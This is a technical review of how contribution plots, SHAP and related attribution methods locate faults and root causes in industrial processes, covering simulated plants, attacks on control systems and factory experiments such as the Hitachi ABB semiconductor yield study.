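A contribution plot is a bar chart of the separate terms. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues call it by far the most popular way to look for the cause of such an alarm, because it is easy to compute and needs no records of earlier faults.

Suppose a tank has readings for the inflow, the outflow and the rate at which the level rises. The rise is proportional to inflow minus outflow. If the two flows vary equally and have a correlation of 0.875, then in standard deviations

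rise = 2 · (inflow − outflow)

A PCA model with two components can reproduce any readings that satisfy this balance. Suppose the level gauge fails and shows a rise of 3 while both flows are average. The closest readings that balance are 0.67 for the inflow, −0.67 for the outflow and 2.67 for the rise. The residuals are −0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, and their squares are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, so each healthy flow meter gets four times the contribution of the broken gauge.

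Engineers call this effect smearing. Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proved that it can put a healthy sensor first however large the fault is, even when only one sensor is faulty. They proposed a different score, the amount by which the SPE would fall if someone replaced reading i with the value that fits the others best:

RBCᵢ = x̃ᵢ² / cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the SPE when reading i alone deviates by one standard deviation. They proved that when a single sensor has a fault much larger than normal variation, no other sensor gets a higher score. But other sensors can tie with it, as they do in the tank example. An inflow of 1.5, an outflow of −1.5 or a rise of 0 would each restore the balance, so all three sensors score 1. A third kind of score, which multiplies each residual by the reading itself, picks out the gauge because the flow readings are zero.

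| | Inflow | Outflow | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary contribution, x̃ᵢ² | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Reconstruction-based, x̃ᵢ²/cᵢ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading times residual, xᵢx̃ᵢ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For smaller faults, normal variation also affects the scores. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults of random size in a process with six variables. Among the faults that the SPE detected, the ordinary contributions identified the right sensor in 78.3% of cases and the reconstruction-based ones in 90.9%.

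Van den Kerkhof and colleagues showed that all three kinds of score smear, and that smearing grows with the correlation between sensors and depends on how many components the engineer keeps in the model. With two faulty sensors at once, none of the three is guaranteed to identify them, and ordinary SPE contributions were right in at most 7% of simulated cases. Looking for the readings furthest from normal worked much better. Contribution plots beat that check only for small faults in a single sensor. The researchers say the problem arises because PCA models "only model correlation, not causation". They recommend using the PCA model to detect a fault and the individual readings to locate it, unless the components have a clear physical meaning.

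Shapley values can also smear a fault onto healthy sensors. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) considers sensors with normally distributed readings. Its value function is the negative logarithm of the readings' probability density, so unusual readings give a high value. If two sensors have a correlation of 0.9, and the first reads exactly its average while the second reads five standard deviations too high, the formula gives about 27 for the first and 40 for the second. Both average about 1 in normal operation. The faulty sensor still ranks first, but the healthy sensor's value grows with the square of the fault, so a large enough fault will push it past any fixed limit. In some of the paper's simulations with correlated sensors, the probability of flagging the healthy sensor approached one as the fault grew. Scoring each sensor on its own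 reading kept that probability reasonably small.

### Smearing is not propagation

Smearing happens in the calculation. The flow meters in the tank example had high contributions although their readings were normal and the flows had not changed. An engineer can see this by plotting the readings.

A fault can also spread through the plant itself. If cooling water arrives too warm, the reactor gets hotter, the controller opens the valve, and both readings actually leave their normal range. Plotting them will confirm that they are abnormal, but it won't show which came first or which an engineer should repair. Better contribution formulas reduce smearing, but they don't solve this problem, because the guarantees above apply to broken sensors, which leave the rest of the plant undisturbed.

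Smearing also makes it harder to recognise known faults. In *Fault Identification in Batch Processes Using Process Data or Contribution Plots*, Wuyts, Gins and colleagues simulated a penicillin fermentation with six kinds of fault, including a drop in agitator power and a drifting oxygen sensor. They trained simple classifiers to name the fault, either from the readings or from their contributions. After the best preparation of the data, a nearest-neighbour classifier was right in 98.4% of cases with the readings and 94.2% with the contributions. With unprepared data the figures were 51.3% and 76.4%, so preparation mattered more than the choice between readings and contributions. Even the high figures don't mean that the largest contribution was the cause, because a classifier can recognise a fault from its consequences.

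### The Tennessee Eastman process

Most tests of SHAP on a simulated plant use the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, describe its layout. It has five main units:

- The reactor turns feeds A, D and E, together with C from a later feed, into the products G and H and a by-product, F.
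- The condenser cools the mixture that leaves the reactor.
- The separator splits it into vapour and liquid.
- The compressor sends the vapour back to the reactor, apart from a purge.
- The stripper removes unreacted material from the liquid and returns it to the reactor. The products leave at the bottom.

Another feed, stream 4, brings substances A, B and C into the stripper, near the end of the line, and they flow from there to the reactor.

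The usual data set has 52 variables: 41 measurements and 11 quantities that controllers adjust. The composition of the reactor feed is available only every six minutes, after a six-minute delay. The simulator can introduce 20 predefined faults, such as a sticking valve or a change in a feed's temperature.

Even when the fault is known, its source may not be among the recorded variables. The data include no measurement of the inlet temperature of the cooling water, the temperature of feed D or the composition of stream 4, each of which is the source of at least one fault. For these faults, every recorded variable that reacts is a consequence, so an attribution method can at best identify one close to the source.

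### Two faults followed through the plant

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network for sequences of data, that classifies the current fault. They averaged the attributions over the first 100 samples after each fault began, then normalised them to average zero across their 53 variables, so a negative score means a below-average attribution.

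They discuss two faults in detail, and the classifier recognised both with 99% accuracy. In fault 11 the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system varies at random. In fault 8 the composition of stream 4 does. The scores for the most relevant variables are:

| Variable | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 11, integrated gradients | Fault 8, SHAP | Fault 8, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
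| Reactor temperature | 5.74 | 4.34 | 0.93 | −0.39 |
| Reactor cooling valve | 4.00 | 5.01 | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| Reactor cooling water, outlet temperature | 0.65 | 2.11 | 1.60 | 6.37 |
| Compressor work | −0.08 | −0.15 | 5.04 | −0.18 |
| Separator cooling water, outlet temperature | 0.35 | 0.23 | 2.28 | −0.24 |
| Stripper temperature | −0.10 | 0.01 | −3.19 | 0.27 |
| Component A in reactor feed | −0.34 | −0.18 | −0.13 | 0.39 |
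| Component C in reactor feed | −0.33 | −0.16 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

For fault 11, both methods give their three highest scores to the same variables, all in the reactor and its cooling system. None of the three is the cause, because they all respond to the change in the incoming water, including the valve, which its controller adjusts. Gravanis and colleagues reasonably consider the result a success, since the attributions lead an operator to the right part of the plant, which could save time in a plant with hundreds of sensors. But someone who took the valve's score of 4.00 as a diagnosis would inspect a valve that was working properly.

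The same three variables also dominate the attributions for other reactor faults. In fault 14 the cooling valve sticks, so the valve is the cause. In fault 17 heat passes less predictably through the reactor's cooling surfaces. If the same variables stand out whether the water is warm, the valve sticks or the heat transfer changes, the operator can use them to decide where to look but not what to repair. In this experiment the classifier already gives the operator more information than that by naming the fault. The attributions would be more useful for a fault the classifier had never seen, but the classifier would then have no correct name for them to explain.

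Fault 8 is harder. SHAP ranks the compressor work and the temperature of the water leaving the separator's cooling system highest, while integrated gradients ranks the reactor's cooling system highest. Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP is more informative here. They argue that variables near the source of a fault should deviate most because the control system absorbs the disturbance further away. SHAP's top two variables did deviate more.

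The flow diagram does not support this reading. The altered gas flows from the stripper to the reactor, then through the condenser and separator to the compressor. On this route, the reactor's cooling system, which integrated gradients picked, comes before both of SHAP's top variables. A pressure change might take a shorter route, since the stripper and the compressor both send gas to the reactor, but the size of a deviation cannot show which route the disturbance took. Controllers can keep a variable near the source almost constant by passing the disturbance on to other variables, so the largest deviation may be far from the source.

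The analyses of the reactor feed come closest to measuring the fault, but their scores are about average. This isn't necessarily a flaw in SHAP, because the analyses arrive late and a classifier that must react quickly has good reason to rely on other variables. The stripper temperature, measured in the first unit that stream 4 reaches, has a SHAP score of −3.19. If the normalised scores keep the sign of the original ones, as this large negative value suggests, the stripper temperature counted strongly against fault 8 in the classifier's calculation. It would rank second by absolute size, ahead of the separator's cooling water, but it is missing from the top features because the authors ranked the scores by signed value.

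For fault 6, the loss of feed A, both methods point to the valve that controls feed A. Gravanis and colleagues find this reasonable, and it does lead to the right pipe, but the valve is again reacting to the fault.

The authors also treat the agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients as a sign that the explanations are sound. But two methods that explain the same model can both pick out the same consequence instead of the cause. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this kind of inference in a very different setting, by changing internal features of language models and measuring the effect. Attribution methods that agreed more with each other did not agree more with the measured effects. The result may not transfer to chemical plants, but for fault 11 the two methods agreed and clearly did not identify the cause.

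### Causal graphs built on a SHAP ranking

Dos Santos and colleagues combined SHAP with causal discovery. They trained three kinds of model to detect faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, ranked the 52 variables by SHAP, and kept the top ten. They then ran five discovery algorithms on these ten and the fault label. The condenser's cooling-water flow and the flow of product from the stripper ranked highest by SHAP and were prominent in all five graphs. The researchers conclude that the causal analysis confirms the SHAP ranking.

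The detector being explained is weaker than its accuracy suggests. The paper's best neural network had an accuracy of 87.2% both with all 52 variables and with ten. But the reported precision, recall and balanced accuracy imply that about 95% of the samples belong to one of the two classes, so a model that always named that class would be about 95% accurate. The figures also imply that the network recognised only about 41% of the samples in the smaller class with all the variables, and 53% with ten. The filter improved the detector, but SHAP still explained a model that often could not tell a fault from normal operation.

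The graphs also disagree about what causes what:

- PC makes the stripper's product flow a starting point of the causal chains.
- NOTEARS, which searches for a graph by numerical optimisation, starts mainly from the reactor's cooling-water flow.
- LiNGAM finds that the stripper temperature has the strongest direct influence on the fault.
- RFCI, a faster version of the FCI algorithm, which extends PC to allow for hidden common causes, puts the temperature of the water leaving the reactor's cooling system directly before the fault.

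An engineer deciding where to intervene would get a different answer from each of the four graphs. All four also have arrows that lead from process variables to the fault. The correct direction is known in advance to be the reverse, because the simulator imposes the fault and the process variables respond to it.

The algorithms' results do have certain well-connected variables in common. This is weaker evidence than five separate confirmations, because all five algorithms used the same data and could only draw arrows among the variables selected with SHAP. Three of them, PC, FCI and RFCI, are also closely related. A fairer test would run the algorithms on all 52 variables and check whether the ones selected with SHAP were still unusually well connected. Dos Santos and colleagues drew one such graph, using RFCI, but present it mainly to show that it is too tangled to read.

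Filtering by SHAP first can also create false links. Suppose the composition of the feed affects both a temperature and a pressure, and a model can detect the fault from those two readings. The composition then adds little to the prediction, gets a low SHAP score, and is filtered out, although it explains why the temperature and pressure move together. Without it, PC cannot make them independent and keeps a line between them, as if one affected the other. This could easily happen with fault 8, where keeping only the ten variables with the highest scores in Gravanis and colleagues' results would remove every analysis of the reactor feed.

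One of the five graphs may contain a sign of the missing variables. In it, FCI drew a double-headed arrow between the condenser's cooling-water flow and the stripper's product flow, which Dos Santos and colleagues interpret as a control loop. But in FCI's output such an arrow normally stands for a hidden common cause, which may be among the 42 variables the filter had already removed.

### An arc furnace with known sensitivities

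For the Tennessee Eastman faults, researchers know where the disturbance starts but not how strongly each variable should count. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, could calculate this for a simulated electric arc furnace, which melts steel. The simulation program can compute its own derivatives, so for each batch they knew exactly how much the carbon content of the steel would change with a small change in each of six settings: two oxygen flows, the power of the arc, the injection of carbon and of ferromanganese, and the rate of adding solids.

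About a week of simulation gave roughly 10,000 batches. Kantz and colleagues trained a linear regression, a group of neural networks and an ensemble of decision trees, adding different amounts of noise to the training data. They then compared five explanation methods with the true derivatives. Three of the methods estimate the model's slope near the current reading, and the other two are SHAP and LIME. The comparison has four steps:

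1. Multiply each feature's explanation by the feature's value, and do the same with the true derivative.
2. Rescale both sets of numbers so that the lowest in each batch is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Average the squared differences between the two sets.
4. Subtract the result from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1.

The slope-based methods did well when the model predicted well, especially the two that average over similar batches. SHAP and LIME did not recover the true sensitivities, even on a simpler test formula with two variables and no noise.

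Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours methods that estimate slopes, and a small example shows how much. Suppose a KPI is 2a + b, both features average 10, and the current readings are a = 10 and b = 12. The true derivatives are 2 and 1, which become 20 and 12 when multiplied by the readings, and 1 and 0 after rescaling. The marginal SHAP values are 0 and 2, because a is at its average. They become 0 and 24 when multiplied by the readings, and 0 and 1 after rescaling. The SHAP values are exactly right, but they get a score of 0, the worst possible, because they depend on how far each reading is from its average.

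The result is still a useful warning to engineers who read SHAP values as sensitivities, but it doesn't show that SHAP was calculated incorrectly or that the model had learned the wrong thing.

Random guessing scores higher when there are more features. When Kantz and colleagues replaced the data with noise, most scores were around 0.55, which they take as the score of a method that has learned nothing. But they measured this on the test formula with two variables. With two features, rescaling always turns one number into 0 and the other into 1, so a guess is right about half the time. With six features whose values are evenly spread, guessing would score about 0.72 on average. A furnace score of 0.7 could therefore be well above the published baseline and still be no better than chance.

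The study's most important limitation for separating causes from consequences is that Kantz and colleagues scored only the simulator's inputs. All of those inputs are causes by design, so no method could wrongly rank a consequence first. The simulator also recorded four results of each batch: the temperatures of the liquid metal and slag, and the shares of silicon dioxide and iron oxide in the slag. Because these results are not settings, they have no derivative to serve as the right answer. It is less clear whether the models also received them as inputs. If they did, even a perfect slope would measure a setting's effect with the four results held fixed, not its full effect on the steel.

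### Attacks on a known sensor or valve

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, ran a much larger test in which the true cause is always one of the recorded variables. They studied cyberattacks in which the value of one sensor or actuator, such as a valve or pump, is replaced with a false one, and the plant then responds physically. They used 89 manipulations of the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and 67 from recorded attacks on two real water systems built for research.

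Fung and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network to predict the next value of every variable from the previous 50 time steps. An alarm went off when the total prediction error was too large. The simplest way to locate the attack is to rank the variables by their individual errors. To use SHAP, they explained the network's prediction for the variable with the largest error. They then measured the manipulated variable's position in the ranking as a fraction of all variables. Lower is better, and guessing would average 0.5.

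At the moment of the alarm, the average position was between 0.19 and 0.22 for SHAP and between 0.14 and 0.19 for the raw errors, depending on the network. Both are far better than guessing. But among 53 variables, a position of 0.2 means about eleventh place, and SHAP did worse than the simpler method. The time between the start of the attack and the alarm made a large difference:

| Alarm after the start of the attack | SHAP | Raw error |
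|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 steps | 0.21–0.28 | 0.20–0.25 |
| 50 to 99 steps | 0.07–0.11 | 0.10–0.23 |
| 100 steps or more | 0.18–0.22 | 0.09–0.15 |

When the alarm comes early, most of the 50 steps the network uses are still normal, and by the time of a late alarm, many other variables have responded to the attack and look abnormal too (the physical propagation described above). The middle row contains only 9 to 12 attacks for each network, so its figures are uncertain. The raw errors did not get worse with late alarms, so propagation seems to have hurt SHAP more than the simpler ranking.

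SHAP had a clear advantage when the attack manipulated an actuator with a continuous range and Fung and colleagues started the 50 steps at the beginning of the attack. It placed the actuator at 0.04 to 0.06 on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.39 for the raw errors. A likely reason is that the largest error appears in a sensor that the actuator affects, and explaining the prediction for that sensor leads back to the actuator. The networks predict each value only from earlier ones, which helps to get the causal direction right. A soft sensor that estimates purity from readings taken at the same moment lacks this time order. For actuators that are only on or off, SHAP's average position was between 0.28 and 0.33. In a real plant, nobody knows when the attack began, so an engineer could choose the best 50 steps only afterwards.

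### Newer methods for finding the source

Several studies from 2026 try to make attributions identify the source of a disturbance. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces one sensor's recent readings with normal ones and measures how far the anomaly score falls. The paper favours the conditional version, whose replacements fit the other sensors' readings, but this can produce the same tie as before in the tank example. With the SPE as the anomaly score, if the gauge falsely rises by 3, the conditional version replaces the inflow reading with 1.5, which removes the alarm as completely as correcting the gauge. The marginal version gives the gauge 0.89 and each flow meter −0.44, so it finds the fault in this case.

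Other tests use artificial data with a known causal graph to check whether attributions credit the features at the start of a causal chain. Sun and colleagues built a data set in which two of four features should have the most influence. Marginal, conditional and asymmetric SHAP all missed part of the influence these two have through other features, while Sun and colleagues' own method came close to the intended values. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compares attributions with true effects in artificial systems of 100 to 1,000 features, and also notes that conditional SHAP ignores the direction of a dependency. Both studies supply their own method with the causal graph, so the comparisons show the value of having a graph but not how to manage without one.

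Takada and Shingaki (2026), in *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, return to the alarms of traditional process monitoring, including the SPE. They warn that a variable with a large shift may be downstream of the change, so they look for the parts of the process that behave differently from before. They describe each variable by an equation that depends on the variables before it, plus its own disturbance. They then replace the normal equations and disturbances with those from the incident, one at a time, and calculate the effect on the average alarm score. Averaging these effects over all orders of replacement gives Shapley values for changes in the process instead of for readings.

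Suppose the feed to a reactor becomes one degree warmer, which makes the reactor three degrees warmer. If the alarm score is the square of the change in reactor temperature, it rises to 9. A contribution plot would assign all 9 to the reactor, the only variable in the score. Takada and Shingaki's method assigns all 9 to the disturbance in the feed and nothing to the reactor, because the reactor still responds to the feed as it always did.

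For linear processes and scores such as the SPE, the method can calculate these values exactly without trying every combination. It also starts from a model of normal operation and adjusts it, because an engineer has few readings from the incident when the alarm goes off. But it requires knowing the causal order of the variables in advance, and hidden common causes can make its results wrong.

The method could not identify the true cause in fault 11 either, because the temperature of the incoming water is not measured. It would have to assign the change to the first recorded variable that the water affects. But if it had separate variables for each moment, so that the control loop did not form a cycle, it should assign nothing to the cooling valve's controller, which still follows the same rule.

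## Factory experiments that acted on an attribution

Nobody has the complete causal graph of a real factory, so the most direct way to check an attribution there is to change what it points to and measure the effect on the KPI. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, did this at a Hitachi ABB semiconductor plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland.

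### From 3,614 readings to two machines

The plant makes transistor chips in batches of 25 silicon wafers. Each batch goes through 200 process steps, including etching, which removes material from the surface, and implantation, which adds impurities to change how the silicon conducts. The plant then cuts each wafer into 62 chips and tests every chip electrically. The yield is the share of chips that pass. To keep the real figures confidential, the company rescaled the yields so that the worst batch in the data scored 0 and the best 100. On this scale the average was 82.1, with a standard deviation of 12.3, and about one batch in ten scored below 65.

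The records covered 1,197 batches with 3,614 parameters each, such as gas pressures, layer thicknesses and counts of particles and scratches. Only one parameter correlated with yield more strongly than 0.25. Senoner and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 957 of the batches. On the other 240, the root mean square error was 9.1 points, compared with 12.4 for always guessing the average, so the model explained a little under half of the variance.

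They then computed SHAP values with the tree method and combined them by process step:

importance of step k = Σ (average absolute SHAP value of parameter j)

where the sum runs over all parameters recorded at step k. For 159 of the 200 steps the importance was below 0.1. The highest values were 4.18 for step 25, an implantation step with 63 parameters, and 2.30 for step 166, an etching step with 173. Production capacity was tight and the company would test only two changes, so the researchers chose these two steps.

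The engineers could not set any of the parameters at the two steps directly, because all of them were measurements. But they suggested that the readings might depend on which machine did the work, and the plant could choose the machine. For each machine, Senoner and colleagues added up the step's SHAP values in every batch it had processed and took the average:

| Step | Machine | Average attribution |
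|---|---|---|
| 25, implantation | QI613 | −13.40 |
| | QI614 | −11.42 |
| | QI615 | 2.40 |
| 166, etching | QP211 | −0.86 |
| | QP212 | 1.57 |
| | QP232 | −12.54 |
| | QP233 | −13.48 |

They therefore proposed sending all wafers through QI615 and QP212. Among the 240 batches not used to train the model, those that had gone through both machines scored 22.7 points higher than the rest. This comparison still used ordinary records, so the batches could also have differed at the other 198 steps.

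Moving from readings to machines changed the causal question. A machine is a common cause that affects both its own readings and the chips, so a reading can rank high merely because it indicates which machine processed the chips. Suppose a dirty implanter also runs at a slightly higher gas pressure. The pressure then predicts a low yield, but lowering it would not remove the dirt. Choosing another machine helps whether the harm comes through the measured pressure or through something nobody measured.

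### The experiment on 24 wafers

The plant produced a new batch of 24 wafers and split it into four groups of six, or 372 chips per group. The groups went through different machines at steps 25 and 166 and through identical machines everywhere else. This is a 2 × 2 factorial design, which tests two changes separately and together. The control group used the machines with the worst average attributions. The normalised yields were:

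| | Etching on QP233 | Etching on QP212 |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation on QI613 | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Implantation on QI615 | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Changing both machines raised the yield by 47.8 points. Changing only the implanter raised it by 12.4 points and changing only the etcher raised it by 47.5, so the etching step had a much larger effect despite its lower importance score.

Senoner and colleagues explain this by how often the plant had used each machine. Importance is an average over all training batches, so a fault that affects fewer batches gets a lower importance even if it does as much damage when it occurs. The worst implanters had processed relatively more batches than the worst etchers. The table of attributions allows a rough check. If a step's SHAP values average about zero over the training data, averages of 2.40 for the good implanter and about −12 for the bad ones mean that the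 bad ones handled about one batch in six. The same calculation gives at most one in nine for the two worst etchers.

This explains the order of the two importance values, but not the sizes of the effects. QI613 and QP233 had almost the same average attribution, which suggested that replacing either machine with the best one would gain about 15 points. The actual gain was 12.4 points for one and 47.5 for the other.

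The combined gain was also oddly small. Senoner and colleagues note that the two effects are not additive, and relate this to the fact that a damaged chip cannot be restored. But if each bad machine ruins a certain set of chips, a chip that both would ruin survives only if the plant replaces both machines. Replacing both should then gain at least 59.9 points, the sum of the two separate gains, but it gained 47.8. Either the bad implanter makes the etcher's damage worse, or the wafers differed by chance.

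### What one batch can show

Splitting a single batch was a good choice because the groups shared the same raw silicon and the other processing steps, so these cannot explain a gap between them. But the sample is effectively smaller than 1,488 chips. According to *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, wafers that go through an implantation step together count as one experimental unit for that step's settings. If the twelve wafers assigned to QI613 went through together, the experiment contains only one run of that machine and cannot distinguish a machine that was unusually dirty that day from one that is always dirty. The paper also does not report the variation between wafers, which would help to judge whether the 12.4 points were due to chance.

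Other evidence makes chance an unlikely explanation for the etcher result. The gain of 47.5 points is almost four times the standard deviation between past batches, and the historical records agree with it. The plant's experts also suggested a mechanism, which is that the loader on one type of etching machine scratches the wafers. For the implanter they suggested particle contamination, but the experimental support is weaker because the better implanter gained 12.4 points with the bad etcher and only 0.3 with the good one.

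The paper's headline figure, a 21.7% fall in yield loss, comes from comparing the group with both changes to the average of past production instead of to the control group. On the normalised scale, the group scored 86.0 and the past average was 82.1, a difference of 3.9 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. About half of past batches had scored above 85.5, so the improved wafers did roughly as well as a typical batch. This is plausible, since most batches had probably gone through good machines already, and the change would mainly prevent the occasional very bad batch. But one batch is not enough to establish an average gain of that size. If the spread between batches stayed the same, the plant would need about 150 batches with each routing for an 80% chance of detecting it.

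The experiment also tested only the two top-ranked steps. It showed that a machine at one of them mattered a great deal, but not that steps with low importance matter less, because nobody changed a machine at such a step. There is some evidence that the nonlinear model was useful. A linear method (the lasso) gave every parameter of the etching step a coefficient of zero, and a single decision tree detected no harm from QP233. Listing the average yield for each machine at each of the 200 steps would be even simpler, and would require neither a model nor SHAP.

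### The later rollout

After the experiment, the company applied the method to another transistor chip, whose yield was low for unknown reasons. The importance values singled out two etching steps, and the engineers changed both. Yield loss in July and August 2020 was 51.3% lower than from February to June.

This is a larger improvement than in the experiment but weaker evidence, because no wafers were made the old way in July and August for comparison. A new supplier, a repaired machine or a change at any other step during the summer would have affected the same figure. The company had also picked this chip because its yield was low, and low yields tend to recover somewhat on their own because part of a bad period is usually bad luck. Senoner and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, so the difference is very unlikely to be random variation between batches, but the p-value cannot show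 what caused it. Sending half of the July wafers along the old route would have shown this, but more chips would have been scrapped.

The rollout is better evidence that the method can suggest things engineers had overlooked. The company confirmed that its usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not detected either step.

### Why the method had a good chance in this plant

Every parameter in the chip data was recorded before the electrical test, so the test result could not have influenced any of them. In a soft sensor for methanol purity, however, the purity affects the top thermometer's reading, which is one of the inputs used to estimate it.

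The order of events did not rule out every symptom, though. A scratch count comes before the test, but it results from the damage that later makes chips fail. Recalibrating the scratch counter to show fewer scratches would not change the yield.

The engineers dealt with this problem by proposing to change machines instead of readings. They then used the method to choose among their proposals, but it worked only for machines the plant had already used. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs too hot. Because its temperature never varies, a model cannot learn that the heat spoils the product, so the temperature gets no attribution.

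The researchers do not claim that SHAP alone found causes, and they write that their model "by itself cannot guarantee causality." They describe its results as suggestions, for which engineers should look for a plausible causal path. In their view, an experiment should determine whether a change improves quality.

### Injection moulding with settings varied by design

The Hitachi ABB researchers trained a model on ordinary records and then experimented, whereas Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, experimented first. On an injection moulding machine, which presses molten plastic into a mould, they varied six settings: injection speed, cooling time, packing pressure, packing time, mould temperature and melt temperature. During packing, the machine keeps pushing plastic into the mould while the part cools.

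They ran 77 combinations of the six settings. In 64 of them, each setting was above or below its midpoint, and together these covered every pattern of high and low. In another 12, they moved one setting and left the other five at their midpoints. In the last one, all six were at their midpoints. They made 20 parts with each combination and weighed all 1,540.

Data of this kind remove much of the ambiguity about cause and consequence. In ordinary plant records, something in the plant decides each setting, as when operators raise the reflux because the feed is watery. In the moulding experiment a plan decided the settings before anyone had made the parts. The weight of a part could not influence them, and neither could anything else that affects the weight, provided the plan was unrelated to it. Observing the settings is then as good as intervening on them:

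E[weight | settings = s] = E[weight | do(settings = s)]

A model that predicts the weight accurately from the settings therefore also predicts how the weight will change if someone changes them. The design also made the settings exactly uncorrelated. Knowing one setting does not change the expected value of another, so for a linear model the marginal and conditional SHAP values are the same.

Muaz and colleagues also left out the machine's pressure and temperature sensors and gave the model only the six settings, which was just as important. An operator could adjust every input, and no consequence of the weight could rank first because none was among the inputs. If they had included a sensor that responds to the plastic in the mould, some of the settings' attribution could have gone to it instead, as happens with the thermometer in plant A even when the draw-off rate varies at random.

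The equation depends on the order of the runs, which NIST's handbook advises randomising. To save time, Muaz and colleagues instead grouped runs with the same mould and melt temperatures. If all the hot-mould runs had taken place in the afternoon, when the plastic pellets had absorbed more moisture and the parts came out 0.05 grams lighter, the model would have attributed that difference to the mould temperature. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a random order would have made it unlikely.

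### Two methods, two different main causes

Muaz and colleagues trained a random forest and a small neural network on the data and explained both models with SHAP and ICE (individual conditional expectation). For a given part, ICE varies one setting over its whole range, keeps the other five as they were, and records how much the predicted weight changes. The researchers then looked at parts for which only one setting had moved away from its midpoint, so that the cause of the unusual weight was known.

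For these parts, SHAP generally ranked the changed setting first. The main exception was cooling time in the random forest. ICE ranked packing time first for every part, whichever setting had changed. The result was the same when Muaz and colleagues replaced weight with the part's flatness. They conclude that SHAP identifies the correct cause, and they say its advantage comes from interactions between settings.

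The interactions are real. In the random forest, raising the packing time from 1.03 to 3.03 seconds added 0.49 grams at a melt temperature of 240 °C but only 0.25 grams at 247 °C. But the two methods can disagree without any interaction. Suppose the weight depends on two settings as 4a + b, both have an average of 0, and both can range from −2 to 2. For a part with a = 0 and b = 2:

- The marginal SHAP values are 0 for a and 2 for b, because only b differs from its average.
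- The ICE ranges are 16 for a and 4 for b, because a has the stronger influence on weight.

SHAP measures which setting accounts for this part's difference from the average, and ICE measures which setting could change the weight most. Both answers are right, and in this experiment both are causal. An engineer who wants to know what went wrong should look at b. One who needs to correct the weight quickly could adjust a, and Muaz and colleagues agree that adjusting the packing time would work. They object that it might disturb other qualities of the part and would leave the setting that had moved uncorrected.

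The test was also easy for SHAP. In a linear model, a setting at its average gets a marginal SHAP value of zero, so when only one setting has moved, that setting must rank first. Kantz and colleagues' score for the arc furnace had the opposite bias, toward methods that measure slopes. A harder test would use the 64 combinations in which all six settings had moved, but it would need a definition of the main cause of a part's weight.

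Even with data from a designed experiment, SHAP relies on the model's predictions for combinations of settings that were never tested. The most extreme packing times occur only in runs with the other settings at their midpoints. To compute SHAP values for a part from one of these runs, the software combines its packing time with settings from other runs, creating combinations the machine never used. The reported errors, about 1% of the range of weights, don't measure how accurate the model is for these combinations, because Muaz and colleagues split the parts at random. The model was therefore trained on about a dozen parts from nearly every combination in the test set. Leaving whole combinations out of the training data would have been a better check.

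### A trial in which one of three candidates failed

Rotari and Kulahci (2025), in *Correlation to causality*, report a confirmation trial with a mixed result. They wanted to know what determines the tensile strength of an industrial 3D printer's products, which is how much pull the products can withstand before they break. The records contained 53 process variables from 18 production batches.

Rotari and Kulahci trained a random forest and, instead of using SHAP, ranked each variable by how much accuracy the forest loses without that variable's information. They did not trust this ranking, because a variable can score well just by being correlated with a cause, so they used a selection method designed for correlated variables. It kept three: a variable describing how the printer forms each thin layer, the temperature at which the layers fuse, and an exposure to light that weakens over time.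 The process engineers found all three plausible and linked them to three printer settings, which the paper calls Factors 1, 2 and 3.

The trial used eight runs to test every combination of a low and a high value for the three factors. Factors 2 and 3 had detectable effects, raising average strength by about 2.7% and 1.7% when changed from low to high. Factor 1 had no detectable effect, although it had passed both the statistical selection and the engineers' review.

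There are at least three possible reasons why Factor 1 showed no clear effect. The reading behind it may not affect strength at all. The reading may affect strength, but the engineers may have linked it to the wrong setting. Or the effect may have been too small to detect, since eight runs without repetition could easily miss an effect half the size of Factor 2's. The two successes are also somewhat less certain than their p-values of 0.005 and 0.031 suggest, because Rotari and Kulahci picked the two largest effects and then estimated the noise from the remaining variation, which makes the chosen effects look more significant. They call the identification tentative and recommend further runs.

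Their general advice is to use records to shorten the list of candidates, have engineers review it, and then run an experiment, which is close to what Senoner and colleagues did. They consider records alone inadequate because a mature process hardly varies, controllers and operators suppress the variation that remains, and older data often come from different operating conditions. The statistician George Box made a similar point about plant records long before SHAP existed. In *Quality Quandaries*, Box (1996) warned that a regression on unplanned data may predict well and still be "totally misleading" about causes.

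There are too few of these trials to estimate how often a top-ranked variable is worth changing. Published results are probably also skewed towards successes, since a company has little reason to write about a setting that made no difference.

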